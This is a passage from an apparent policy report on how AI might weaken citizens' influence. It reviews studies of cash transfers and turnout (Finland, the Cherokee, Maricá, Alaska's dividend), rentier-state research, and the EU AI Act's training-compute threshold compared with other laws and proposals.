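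A much longer-lasting payment also did not raise turnout among adults. The Eastern Cherokee in North Carolina opened a casino in the 1990s and began sharing part of the profits among all members of the tribe. *Intergenerational effects of a casino-funded family transfer program on educational outcomes* puts the payments at an average of about $5,000 a year since 1996. Researchers had been following a group of local children, Cherokee and non-Indian, since 1993. In *Human Capital and Voting Behavior across Generations*, Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2020) used voting records to compare the Cherokee families with neighbours who received nothing. The payments had no effect on whether the parents voted. In an earlier working paper, Akee and colleagues describe this estimate as precise and report that it held for both richer and poorer parents.

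The results were very different for the children, who were between 13 and 17 when the payments began. Those from poorer households were more likely to vote as adults. The increase reported in the working paper was 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on the recipients' age and the measure of voting. The payments did not raise voting among children from better-off households, so the gap between the two groups narrowed.

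The parents' own voting did not change, so the poor children cannot have learned to vote more from them. Akee and colleagues think the payments may have increased the children's voting by making them more likely to finish high school on time and by improving their social skills. However, tribal membership was not randomly assigned, and a profitable casino may have changed more than household income. For example, if the tribe had also spent casino money on schools, the children would have benefited but their parents would not, which matches the pattern Akee and colleagues found.

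### The same money with fewer conditions

In January 2017 Finland's government began paying a basic income of €560 a month to 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58. It chose them at random and did not let them refuse. About 173,000 others stayed on ordinary unemployment benefit, which was worth about the same. Recipients kept the basic income for two years, even if they found a job or stopped looking for one. Those on ordinary benefit lost it once they found work, and risked losing it if they did not follow the plan they had agreed with the employment office.

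The first election came in April 2017, after only four payments. Hirvonen and colleagues matched 655 recipients and 53,867 people in the control group to electronic voting records. They also used age, sex, education, income, occupation and place of residence to predict how likely each person was to vote. The intervals below are calculated from their standard errors.

| Group and election | Turnout without basic income | Effect, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
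|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 2017 | 36% | +2.9 | −0.2 to 6.0 |
| Quarter least likely to vote, 2017 | 20% | −1.1 | −7.6 to 5.4 |
| Middle half, 2017 | 35% | +6.5 | 1.2 to 11.8 |
| Quarter most likely to vote, 2017 | 54% | −1.0 | −6.7 to 4.7 |
| Middle half, 2019 | 51% | +4.9 | 0.6 to 9.2 |

The average effect of 2.9 points amounts to about 19 extra voters among the 655, and the interval just includes zero. The evidence is better for the middle half, whom Hirvonen and colleagues call *marginal voters* because they vote in some elections but not others. Campaigns that encourage people to vote also tend to work best on this group, since regular voters need no encouragement and a little encouragement is not enough for people who hardly ever vote. A second method of predicting who would vote gave a larger effect of 8.4 points on marginal voters.

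The effect outlasted the payments, which ended in December 2018. Marginal voters were still 4.9 percentage points more likely to vote in the parliamentary election of April 2019. By the municipal elections of 2021, the estimate had fallen to 3.3 points, and Hirvonen and colleagues could no longer distinguish it from zero. Voting is partly a habit, so the effect may have lasted through a small reinforcing loop, in which voting once makes a person more likely to vote again. If so, the loop was too weak to sustain the effect, since only two-thirds to three-quarters of it carried over from each election to the next. The estimates are too imprecise to show how fast the effect was fading.

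### A payment to a quarter of a town

The Brazilian municipality of Maricá, near the city of Rio de Janeiro, has used oil royalties to pay a basic income since 2014. When Araújo (2023) studied the programme in *Mobilization versus Mitigation*, about 42,000 of the 165,000 inhabitants were receiving 170 reais a month, or about $35. To qualify, people had to have lived in Maricá for three years and earn less than three times the minimum wage. The payment comes in mumbuca, a local currency that people can spend only in Maricá.

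Araújo compared turnout at polling stations in Maricá with turnout in the 91 other municipalities of Rio de Janeiro state from 1998 to 2020. Turnout followed similar trends before 2014. Afterwards it was 3.0 percentage points higher in Maricá than the comparison predicted (95 percent interval 2.1 to 3.9). Adjusting for voters' schooling, age and sex reduced the estimate to 1.9 points (1.4 to 2.4).

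These intervals are narrow because Araújo had more than 360,000 observations from polling stations, but only one municipality introduced the payment. Anything else that happened in Maricá at the same time could have produced the same result. Oil had already more than quadrupled Maricá's revenue per head between 2003 and 2013, and revenue then grew even faster, so Maricá could probably afford better services as well as a basic income. Araújo found a similar effect when he compared Maricá only with other municipalities in the oil zone, but Maricá received more of the royalties than any of them.

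The effect is also surprisingly large for such a small payment. If recipients made up a quarter of the voters and nobody else changed their behaviour, a 3-point rise across the town would require a 12-point rise among recipients, nearly twice the effect on Finland's marginal voters.

Turnout in Maricá stayed roughly constant after 2014 while it fell elsewhere in the state. Araújo concludes that the payments kept existing voters voting but did not bring in new ones. Brazil requires most adults to vote, but the fine for not voting is less than a dollar, and about a fifth of registered voters stay home. If AI made people less inclined to vote, preventing a decline in turnout could be as valuable as raising it, but the evidence from a single town is weak.

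### Explanations for the disagreement

The table sets out some of the differences that might explain the results.

| Recipients | Who paid | What changed | Age | Effect on turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-income Americans | Non-profits | More money | 21–40 | None found |
| Cherokee parents | The tribe | More money | Adults | None found |
| Poorer Cherokee children | The tribe, through the household | More money | 13–17 at the start | +8 to 20 points |
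| Unemployed Finns | The state | Fewer conditions, and more money for those who found work | 25–58 | +2.9 points |
| Residents of Maricá | The municipality | More money | Mostly adults | +1.9 to 3.0 points |

The American trial may have had no effect because private donors funded it. A payment from the state might make people more interested in politics, or make them feel that the state cares about them. OpenResearch favours this kind of explanation for why studies of government transfers find larger political effects. It also fits the survey results, since trust in parliament rose among Finnish recipients of the basic income, while the Americans' trust in government did not change. But the trials also differed in what recipients got. The Americans got extra money, while most of the Finns got about the same money as before with fewer conditions. Either difference could account for the results.

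The Cherokee payments are hard to fit into this explanation. They came from the tribe, but Akee and colleagues studied elections for president and Congress, so any increase in parents' interest in tribal politics might not have shown up. In Finland, the national government paid for the basic income, but the first effect appeared in municipal elections, so recipients do not seem to have been rewarding the politicians who paid them.

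The difference between Cherokee parents and children suggests that age matters too. Adults may have settled habits that money alone does not change, while teenagers have not yet had the chance to vote. A basic income might therefore have its main effect on turnout many years later, through the children who grew up with it. Neither randomised trial lasted long enough to show this. But Finland's marginal voters were 41 on average, so adults can still change.

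The effect might also depend on how often people voted to begin with. If the American sample contained many people who always voted and many who never did, the money could have changed whether only a few people voted. Average turnout is a poor measure of how many people could be swayed. In 2019 the Finns least likely to vote had a turnout of 38 percent, higher than that of the middle half in 2017, but the basic income did not increase it. Finland also registers voters automatically, whereas most unregistered Americans must register before election day, so the same small increase in motivation could produce more extra votes in Finland.

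The two randomised trials may not disagree. An effect of 1 or 2 points is within the Finnish interval and would have been hard to detect in the American trial. Nobody has run the same experiment in both countries, so we cannot tell how much of the apparent difference is real.

### Whether the conditions mattered more than the amount

Hirvonen and colleagues tried to separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conditions by dividing the Finnish recipients by whether they found work. Those who stayed unemployed got about the same amount as the control group, with fewer conditions, while those who found a job got the €560 on top of their pay. If extra money makes people vote, turnout should have risen most among those with jobs.

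The basic income raised turnout by 5.4 points (interval 0.3 to 10.5) among people who were unemployed for more than nine months of 2017. Among people who were employed for more than nine months, the estimated effect was −2.3 points (interval −12.3 to 7.7). The first group had gained freedom from conditions and the second had gained money, so this pattern would fit Meadows' ranking of rules above numbers.

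The comparison is too weak to establish this. The two groups differ by 7.7 points, but the interval runs from −3.7 to 19.1, which includes zero. Hirvonen and colleagues also had to classify people by their employment over most of the year, though the election was in April, so some people counted as employed may have received little or no extra money by then. Others may have gained little because a job reduced their housing or child benefits.

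The basic income did not remove all conditions either, because many recipients also claimed other benefits that required them to look for work. In the first year, 65 percent of recipients still drew up an employment plan, compared with 70 percent of the control group, and they averaged 97 days in employment programmes, compared with 110. They probably noticed the loss of the threat more than any change in what they had to do.

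The groups also differed in ways other than money and conditions. Recipients got a letter telling them about the basic income, while the control group did not know about the experiment. Recipients also knew that they would get €560 every month for two years, and that security might affect people even when the amount is the same. Their first basic income payment came in January 2017, at about the same time as their last unemployment benefit, so many had some extra cash three months before the election.

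The survey evidence gives some support to the idea that the conditions had an effect. Recipients' trust in parliament was 0.17 standard deviations higher than the control group's, and their sense that they could influence social issues was 0.23 higher. But the interviews took place at the end of 2018, more than a year and a half after the first vote, so they cannot establish that trust rose before people voted. Only 28 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered the survey. Trust also rose among people who rarely voted, but they did not vote more.

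A better test would have four groups: one on the existing benefit, one with more money, one with fewer conditions and one with both. In Finland, only people who found work had both, and nobody received more money with the usual conditions. Until someone runs such a trial, the claim that conditions matter more than amounts is a plausible hypothesis supported by one suggestive experiment. If the claim is true, a government might increase participation at little extra cost by relaxing the rules of its existing benefits. The Finnish basic income itself was an expensive way to do so, at about €95,000 per extra vote, based on a net cost of €5.5 million and perhaps 58 extra voters in 2017 if the effect held for all 2,000 recipients.

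### Turnout and influence

A group's political influence depends not only on its own turnout but also on how many others vote and on what politicians do afterwards. Suppose unemployed people make up a tenth of an electorate and vote at the Finnish rate of 36 percent, while everyone else votes at 63 percent. Unemployed people then cast 6.0 percent of the votes. Raising their turnout by 2.9 percentage points would increase this share to 6.4 percent, still well below a tenth. If a universal payment raised turnout by the same proportion in every group, each group's share of the vote would not change.

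Extra votes can still matter. Akee and colleagues cite studies finding that who votes affects who wins and which policies the winners adopt. But those studies come from countries where governments also depend on people's work and taxes, a dependence that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken.

A loss of government responsiveness could outweigh any gain in turnout. Suppose people's influence through elections is the number who vote multiplied by how much the government responds to each of them. In Finland, a rise in turnout from 36 to about 39 percent increased the number of voters by 8 percent. If the government also became half as responsive, influence would fall by 46 percent. Real elections are not this simple, but governments can hold elections with high turnout that change nothing, as in the Soviet Union, which regularly reported turnouts of over 99 percent.

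The American trial tracked eight activities, such as contacting a politician, which gives a fuller picture of participation than voting alone. But these activities measure how much effort people make, not whether anyone acts on it, and they don't include strikes.

Cash may also make people more satisfied with whoever is in power. Recipients in the OpenResearch trial felt somewhat warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. Broockman and colleagues suspect that people in a better mood gave politicians some of the credit. Araújo describes a related pattern in Brazil, where Bolsa Família, a large national cash programme with conditions attached, won the governing party support among the poor without raising turnout. Rulers could gain from such goodwill without giving recipients more say in government.

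### Short payments to a few people

All the recipients in these studies lived in societies that still depended on human work. The unemployed Finns are closer to the people Kulveit and colleagues have in mind, because employers did not need their work at the time. But the state that paid them depended on other Finns' work, and many of the recipients could hope to be employed again.

The low turnout among unemployed Finns suggests that turnout might fall if far more people lost their jobs. Turnout was 27 percentage points lower among unemployed Finns than among employed Finns, and the basic income closed about a tenth of that gap. Losing a job probably causes only part of the gap, since unemployed people also differ in age and education. But if it caused even a third, losing a job would lower turnout by about three times as much as the basic income raised it.

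The trials were also too small to affect politics as a whole. No party would change its policies to win the support of 1,000 people spread across two large states, and the recipients had no organisation through which to make demands. *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers* similarly notes that the American trial could not reproduce the economic effects of a programme for everyone eligible. A national payment would change wages, prices and taxes, and might change what elections were about.

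A permanent payment could give millions of people a shared reason to vote, and those voters could then defend and enlarge it. For example, both American parties competed to raise retirees' Social Security benefits before the benefits were indexed to inflation. The Cherokee payments continued for years but did not increase parents' voting in American elections, though those elections did not decide how the tribe shared its profits. Alaska's annual dividend is a closer match because state politicians control its size, and some researchers have linked it to higher turnout.

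Permanent payments could also weaken people's influence. Someone whose whole income comes from the state has more to lose by opposing the government than a recipient in a trial, whose payments will end on a known date whatever they do. The Finnish recipients gained some security against officials because the rules guaranteed their money for two years. A government that no longer needed its citizens' work could rewrite such rules, and a threat to stop the payments would be powerful because people could not replace them with wages.

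## Alaska's dividend and governments that do not depend on taxpayers

Since 1982, Alaska has paid almost every resident an equal sum each year, whether or not they work. The money comes from invested oil income, and the state has no income tax. Alaska therefore resembles, on a small scale, a country whose government is funded by taxes on AI companies and distributes part of the revenue to residents. The payment seems to increase voter turnout, but voters have not been able to protect the formula used to calculate it.

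### From oil royalties to a cheque

In 1976, with large oil revenues on the way, Alaskans amended their constitution to create the Alaska Permanent Fund. At least a quarter of the state's royalties and similar income from minerals goes into the fund, which invests it. The legislature can spend the investment earnings, but it cannot spend the principal without another amendment. The fund's aims were to save for the future and to prevent wasteful spending, according to the state supreme court's opinion on the dividend, *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (Winfree, 2017).

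In 1980 the legislature decided to pay residents a dividend that was larger the longer they had lived in Alaska. The US Supreme Court ruled that this violated the right to equal protection, so the first dividends, in 1982, were $1,000 for everyone. Since then, state law has set out this formula:

dividend = 0.5 × 0.21 × (the fund's net income over five years) / (number of eligible residents)

Residents together get a little over half of what the fund earns in an average year. In 2016 the formula produced about $1.36 billion, which implies the fund had earned about $13 billion over five years. Each resident would have received about $2,000.

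Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of that money, which reduced each cheque to $1,022. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a three-quarters vote, but it met in July and did not hold one. Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators then sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the formula transfer the money automatically, so the governor could not veto the transfer.

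In August 2017 the court rejected this. The constitution's framers thought reserving revenue for a particular purpose was "a fiscal evil", because it took control of spending away from elected officials. The 1976 amendment made an exception only for money going into the fund, so the dividend, which is paid out of the fund, has to compete for funding every year like any other state programme. Wielechowski called for an amendment to put the formula in the constitution, according to the Anchorage Daily News (2017). That would need the legislature's approval and then a public vote.

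Politicians have set the amount in several ways since.

| Year | Payment | How the state arrived at it |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | $1,000 | First dividend |
| 2016 | $1,022 | The governor vetoed about half of the formula amount |
| 2022 | $3,284 | Legislators chose a large payment in a year of high oil prices |
| 2024 | $1,702 | About a quarter of the state's yearly draw on the fund, plus $298 for energy costs |
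| 2025 | $1,000 | Legislators wrote the amount into the budget |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $1,000 in the budget, plus $200 for energy costs |

US prices have more than tripled since 1982, so the basic $1,000 dividend in 2026 buys less than a third of what the first dividend bought.

The argument over the 2026 payment was typical. In April a House committee voted for about $3,800 per person, while Senate leaders held out for $1,000, as KMXT's *Alaska Senate leaders still aiming for $1,000 dividend despite high oil prices* (2026) reported. With nearly 600,000 recipients, every $100 on the cheque costs the state about $60 million, so the committee's dividend would have cost $2.3 billion. The full House then passed a budget with a $1,500 dividend and nearly $158 million in extra money for schools, or about $260 per recipient, according to Smith's *Alaska House passes draft operating budget with a $1,500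 PFD* (2026). Once the legislature settles on an amount, the governor may lower it but not raise it.

### Larger cheques and higher turnout

The dividend arrives about a month before election day, and for most of its history its size depended on the fund's investment returns, which ordinary Alaskans cannot affect. *Unconditional cash transfers & voter turnout* (James, Rivera and Smith, 2025) used changes in the dividend's size to test whether larger cheques make people more likely to vote. An increase of 10 percent, or about $190, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 percentage points, mainly among young and poor people. Survey answers suggest that the money made people less apathetic about voting.

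The American cash trial described earlier found no such effect from $1,000 a month. The difference might be because Alaska's payment comes from a government that recipients are about to vote on, because everyone gets it at the same time, or because the governor can cut it. The larger effect in elections for governor fits the idea that people vote because they have a stake in the result, but it could also mean that presidential elections already attract most of the people whom a cheque might persuade to vote.

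The estimate probably holds only for modest changes in the size of the cheque. At the same rate, a cheque of $3,800 instead of $1,200 would raise turnout by 19 points, which is hard to believe. Alaska has also elected a governor only twelve times since the first dividend, so a few unusually exciting or dull campaigns could influence the result. Elections since 2016 are harder to interpret, because politicians who expect a close contest may vote for a larger cheque.

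Loeffler (2022), in *Does a universal basic income affect voter turnout?*, compared Alaska with the rest of the country from 1978 to 2000 and also found a positive effect. Each extra $1,000 was associated with a 4.3-point rise in turnout over the whole period. This is similar in size to the estimate by James and colleagues, which works out at 7.4 points per $1,000 for governors' elections alone.

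Loeffler's estimate for the introduction of the dividend is less reliable. She put the increase in turnout in 1982 at 8.3 percentage points, or 18.2 after adjusting for other differences between states. The adjustments more than double the estimate, so it depends heavily on them, and her data include only two elections before the dividend. Alaska had also repealed its income tax in 1980, so her comparison combines the effect of paying residents with the effect of no longer taxing their income.

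An older Alaskan payment appears to have had the opposite effect. In the 1970s the state paid a bonus to elderly people who had lived there for at least 25 years. A study by Paasha Mahdavi, as summarised by Loeffler, found that applicants whom the state approved before the 1976 election were less likely to vote. Mahdavi suggested that they put their own consumption ahead of politics. The sample was small, and people who had waited years for a new bonus may have reacted differently from people who get a cheque every autumn.

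### Whether oil money makes governments less responsive

Mahdavi's result fits the argument about rentier states. A government funded by oil does not need to tax its people, so they have less reason to demand a say and the government has less reason to give them one. It can also spend oil revenue to keep them content.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. He found some evidence that low taxes and generous spending weakened demands for democracy, and that oil revenue also paid for repression.

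Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo replied in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways that such comparisons miss. A country might have had a weak state and an autocratic ruler long before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that these did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on natural resources. Some of their results suggested that resources helped democracy.

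In 2014 Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that oil had hindered transitions to democracy since about 1980. Their explanation is that foreign companies kept much of the income from oil until governments in developing countries took control of it in the 1970s. If this explanation is right, the harm comes from the government collecting the income. That would be a problem for plans to protect people's influence by taxing AI companies, because the more revenue the tax raised, the less the government would need its citizens.

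This evidence is mainly about whether autocracies become democracies. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Alaska also had elections, courts and a free press before the oil money came. A country with strong institutions might therefore keep them while taxing AI heavily, although Norway and Alaska have both always needed their people's work.

*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) applies the rentier argument to AI, but claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil has paid for jobs, subsidies and public services. Saudi Arabia is a better example of relative disempowerment, since many of its citizens live comfortably but cannot vote in national elections.

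### Experiments with taxpayers

If the rentier argument is right, people should demand more of a government when it starts to tax them. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, tested this in Kananga, a city in the Democratic Republic of Congo where hardly anyone had ever paid property tax. In 2016 the provincial government sent collectors door to door in a randomly chosen subset of the city's 356 neighbourhoods. They registered property owners and asked for a tax of about $2, roughly a day's income according to Weigel's post on a World Bank blog. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were still supposed to go and pay the tax themselves.

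The government also held public meetings and set up a box for anonymous evaluations of its work.

| | Without collectors | With collectors |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who paid the tax | 0.1% | 11.6% |
| Residents who came to a meeting or submitted an evaluation | about 16% | about 21% |

Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in travel and lost time, so the extra participation shows determination. Weigel measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that the effect was fading.

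People who paid were no more likely to take part than people who did not. Many residents instead seem to have used the unpaid tax to bargain. At the meetings, they asked for better services or more say in return for paying in future. One asked why anyone should pay while the government did nothing about the erosion threatening their neighbourhoods. Weigel concludes that bargaining fits the evidence best. But some people took part after they had paid and had nothing left to withhold, and the visits may also have convinced residents that the government was more capable than they had thought.

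If bargaining explains the result, taxation gives people influence only when they can refuse to pay. Refusing is hard for employees in rich countries, whose employers deduct the tax before paying their wages. ICTD, a research centre on taxation and development, also points out that many residents had never been asked for the tax before, so their response might weaken as they got used to it.

Paler's *Keeping the Public Purse* (2013) used experiments with 1,863 people in Indonesia to compare how they respond to taxes and to windfalls. She found that people were more motivated to monitor and punish governments when they paid taxes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*. Other researchers later reran her analysis and reproduced seven of eight claims, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*. But in experiments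 by Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues in Ghana and Uganda, people demanded as much accountability for oil and aid money as for taxes.

The link between taxes and citizens' demands is therefore plausible but not universal. These experiments also measured only what citizens did, and the rentier argument depends just as much on whether officials have to respond to those demands.

### How sharing AI's wealth could shift the burden

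Kulveit and colleagues think that redistribution could make the economy more responsive to people but the state less so. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the government taxes AI companies and shares out the money. People can then afford to buy things again, so firms have a reason to make what people want. But the government no longer needs people's taxes, and people now need its payments. Keeping the economy responsive to people therefore depends on the state, which has less reason than before to respond to them.

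In this scenario, people lose influence over the state, and the state gains economic leverage over them. The table illustrates both changes. Its first figure is close to the share of US federal revenue that comes from taxes on labour, and the others are assumptions.

| | Government that taxes workers | Government that taxes AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue from taxes on work | 75% | 5% |
| Revenue lost if a fifth of that work stops | 15% | 1% |
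| Share of a typical household's income that comes from the state | 5% | 90% |
| Income the household loses if the state halves its payments | 2.5% | 45% |

A larger payment would raise the third figure in the right-hand column, and so increase the leverage, without restoring the government's dependence on its people.

Alaska's finances have moved a long way towards the right-hand column. In its latest financial year, the Permanent Fund supplied about two-thirds of the state's unrestricted revenue, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026). Households are still firmly in the left-hand column. Someone who earns $50,000 and receives a $1,200 dividend gets only 2.3 percent of their income from it, so a threat to withhold it would not frighten many people.

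Alaskans care about the dividend. Candidates promise a larger one every election year, as the columnist Persily (2026) complains in *PFD promises are a political pest that spoils summer*. The dividend raises turnout, and three politicians went to court to defend it. Yet a governor halved it, and the formula still has no constitutional protection. On a narrow reading, this supports Kulveit and colleagues, since even an organised public with the vote could not make the state keep to a payment written into law.

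Alaska's government cut the dividend mostly to fund schools and other services, which voters also want and which an income tax would otherwise have to pay for, not because it had stopped caring about voters. Cutting the dividend works like taxing every resident the same amount. A $1,000 cut takes $4,000 from a family of four, which is 10 percent of a $40,000 income but 1 percent of a $400,000 income, so rich Alaskans have a reason to prefer such cuts to an income tax. In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, Keithley (2026) objects to the cuts because they hurt families on low and middle incomes.

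Cuts could also weaken the opposition to further cuts. If a smaller cheque makes young and poor people less likely to vote, politicians have less to fear from reducing it again. A $190 change in the cheque changes turnout by 1.4 points, so this loop would sustain itself only if politicians took another $136 off the next cheque for each point of turnout lost. The record shows no steady decline, since the payment recovered to $3,284 six years after the veto and then fell again.

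### A larger cheque, a protected formula or shares

A larger dividend would help poor families and might raise voter turnout, but it would not make the state need its residents any more than it does now. The state would still own the fund and could cut the payment the next year.

Putting the formula in the constitution would change the rules, and Meadows ranked rule changes well above changes to numbers. At present, a governor who vetoes part of the dividend needs only 16 of the 60 legislators to block an override. With a constitutional formula, a cut would require another amendment and a public vote. Constitutional protection can make a large difference. The same politicians controlled the fund and the dividend, but the constitution protects the fund's principal, while the dividend depends on ordinary law. The fund, including earnings that the legislature can spend, has grown to $91.9 billion,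 while the dividend has risen and fallen with politics.

Someone would still have to choose the percentages in a constitutional formula, and a bad choice could leave schools short of money for decades. The formula also would not make the state depend on its residents. It would protect them as long as courts enforced the constitution and officials obeyed the courts, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that kind of restraint to weaken.

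Individually owned shares would go further. If Alaska divided the fund equally among 600,000 residents, each would own about $153,000 of investments. The $3.8 billion that the fund now sends to the state each year would come to about $6,300 per person. To keep paying for the same services, the state would have to tax back about $5,300 of that, leaving each resident with $1,000, the same as the basic dividend in 2026.

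Nobody would be richer, but the state would have to ask residents for money that it now simply takes. Residents would see what the government costs them, and Weigel's evidence suggests they might demand more in return. The state would again have a reason to keep them cooperative, even if none of them worked. This is the only one of the three changes that could restore a balancing loop between the government and the people who pay for it, and it could do so without changing the size of the payment.

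The arrangement could easily fail, though. A family with urgent bills might sell its shares, as many Russians did with the vouchers they received when their government privatised state companies in the 1990s. Within a generation a few investors might own most of the fund. A ban on sales would prevent this, but owners who cannot sell have less control over their property. The state would also still decide who owns what. A government with automated police could confiscate shares as well as cancel dividends, although confiscation is harder to disguise as a routine budget decision.

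The proposed American AI wealth fund would hold shares for the public collectively, as Alaska's fund does. If those shares came with votes, it would matter a great deal whether citizens or politicians cast them.

### Where Alaska is a poor guide

Alaskans have sources of influence that Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose. Most Alaskans still work for a living. Jones and Marinescu found in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* that the dividend had no effect on employment and raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Alaskans also teach in the state's schools, run its offices and serve in its police, so the government depends on their work even though it does not tax their wages. If they dislike how it treats them, they can take their skills to another state. An AI-funded government might not mind if people left, and they might have nowhere better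 to go if other governments had changed in the same way.

The federal government also limits what Alaska can do. Residents pay federal taxes and vote in federal elections, and the US Supreme Court stopped Alaska from paying newcomers smaller dividends. A national government funded by AI revenue would have no such authority above it.

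## The EU's training-compute cutoff for AI models

The EU's AI Act, a law published in July 2024, places extra duties on companies whose AI models took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) arithmetic operations to train. These are called *floating-point operations*, or FLOP. Lawmakers chose this cutoff to identify models that could cause very large-scale harm, not to protect people's influence, so a fair assessment starts with how well it identifies those models.

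### Estimating training compute

A language model contains billions of internal numbers called *weights*, which training adjusts. (Engineers also call them parameters, but here that word keeps its earlier meaning.) During training the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text. Each prediction takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to improve the weights takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly

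training compute = 6 × weights × tokens

PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission, the EU's executive. A model with 3.8 billion weights learns from 3.3 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) = 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

This is less than a hundredth of the cutoff. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion weights, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, estimates its training compute at 3.8 × 10²⁵. By the same formula, that corresponds to about 15.6 trillion training tokens.

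A company can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the training time. In another of the Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s and used 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, so each chip performed about 490 trillion operations a second. At that speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 24 days. The largest known AI data centre has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If all of it could train one model at the same efficiency, it would pass the cutoff in under four hours.

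### What happens above 10²⁵

A general-purpose model falls under the EU AI Act's stricter rules if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any such model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them (European Commission, *Article 51*). Lawyers call these models *general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. The Act defines systemic risk as covering serious effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that can spread widely (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). The European Commission's examples include easier development of biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models.

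Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. INNOQ's *Article 55* lists the extra duties for models with systemic risk:

- test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- report serious incidents without undue delay
- protect the model and its hardware against attack

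A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the cutoff, or of learning that a model will pass it. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider can contest the presumption of systemic risk by arguing in its notification that the model's specific characteristics make it an exception. If the Commission finds the argument too weak, the duties apply.

The Commission can also designate a model below the cutoff, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The provider can ask the Commission to reconsider after six months, but only with new reasons.

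These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model, require safety measures, or have the model withdrawn from the market, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission says it prefers to start with technical discussions. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

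An amending law adopted in May 2026 delayed other parts of the Act but did not change the 10²⁵ cutoff. The rules for high-risk uses of AI now start in December 2027 and August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

The European Commission can change the threshold by a *delegated act*, a rule that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. It is supposed to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review, but the review has been slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that by July 2025 France and Germany had already pressed for a higher threshold to spare local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI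 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change.

### Other cutoffs in laws and proposals

American measures set the cutoff ten times higher than the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, both signed in late 2025, use the same cutoff and add a condition on revenue.

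Proposed international agreements would go further and forbid some training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) collects the limits from four of these proposals, whose lead authors are Ananthi Al Ramiah, Aaron Scher, Andrea Miotti and Anthony Aguirre.

| Measure | Training compute (FLOP) | Revenue condition | What applies above the line | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | In force |
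| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Fuller duties above $500 million a year | Published safety plans, incident reports | Signed September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Above $500 million a year, as agreed at signing | Published safety plans, incident reports | Signed December 2025 |
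| Scher's proposal | 10²² and 10²⁴ | None | Monitoring, then a ban | Proposal |
| Al Ramiah's proposal | 10²⁵ | None | A ban | Proposal |
| Miotti's and Aguirre's proposals | 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ | None | A licence, then a ban | Proposals |

A revenue condition exempts universities and small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a company's models are. Investors can give an AI company billions of dollars before it sells anything, so a company could train one of the world's most powerful models with less than $500 million in sales.

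The lowest limits in the table would be the hardest to enforce. At the chip speed in the Commission's example, a developer with 1,000 H100s could exceed a limit of 10²⁴ in 24 days. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a data centre with 10,000 chips can usually be recognised in satellite images by its cooling equipment, but one with 1,000 looks much like a hospital or a supermarket. Scher's proposal therefore also includes monitoring groups of as few as 16 H100s. The EU has an easier task because it deals mostly with companies that want to sell their models openly, though it still relies on them to report their own figures.

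### How the cutoff ages

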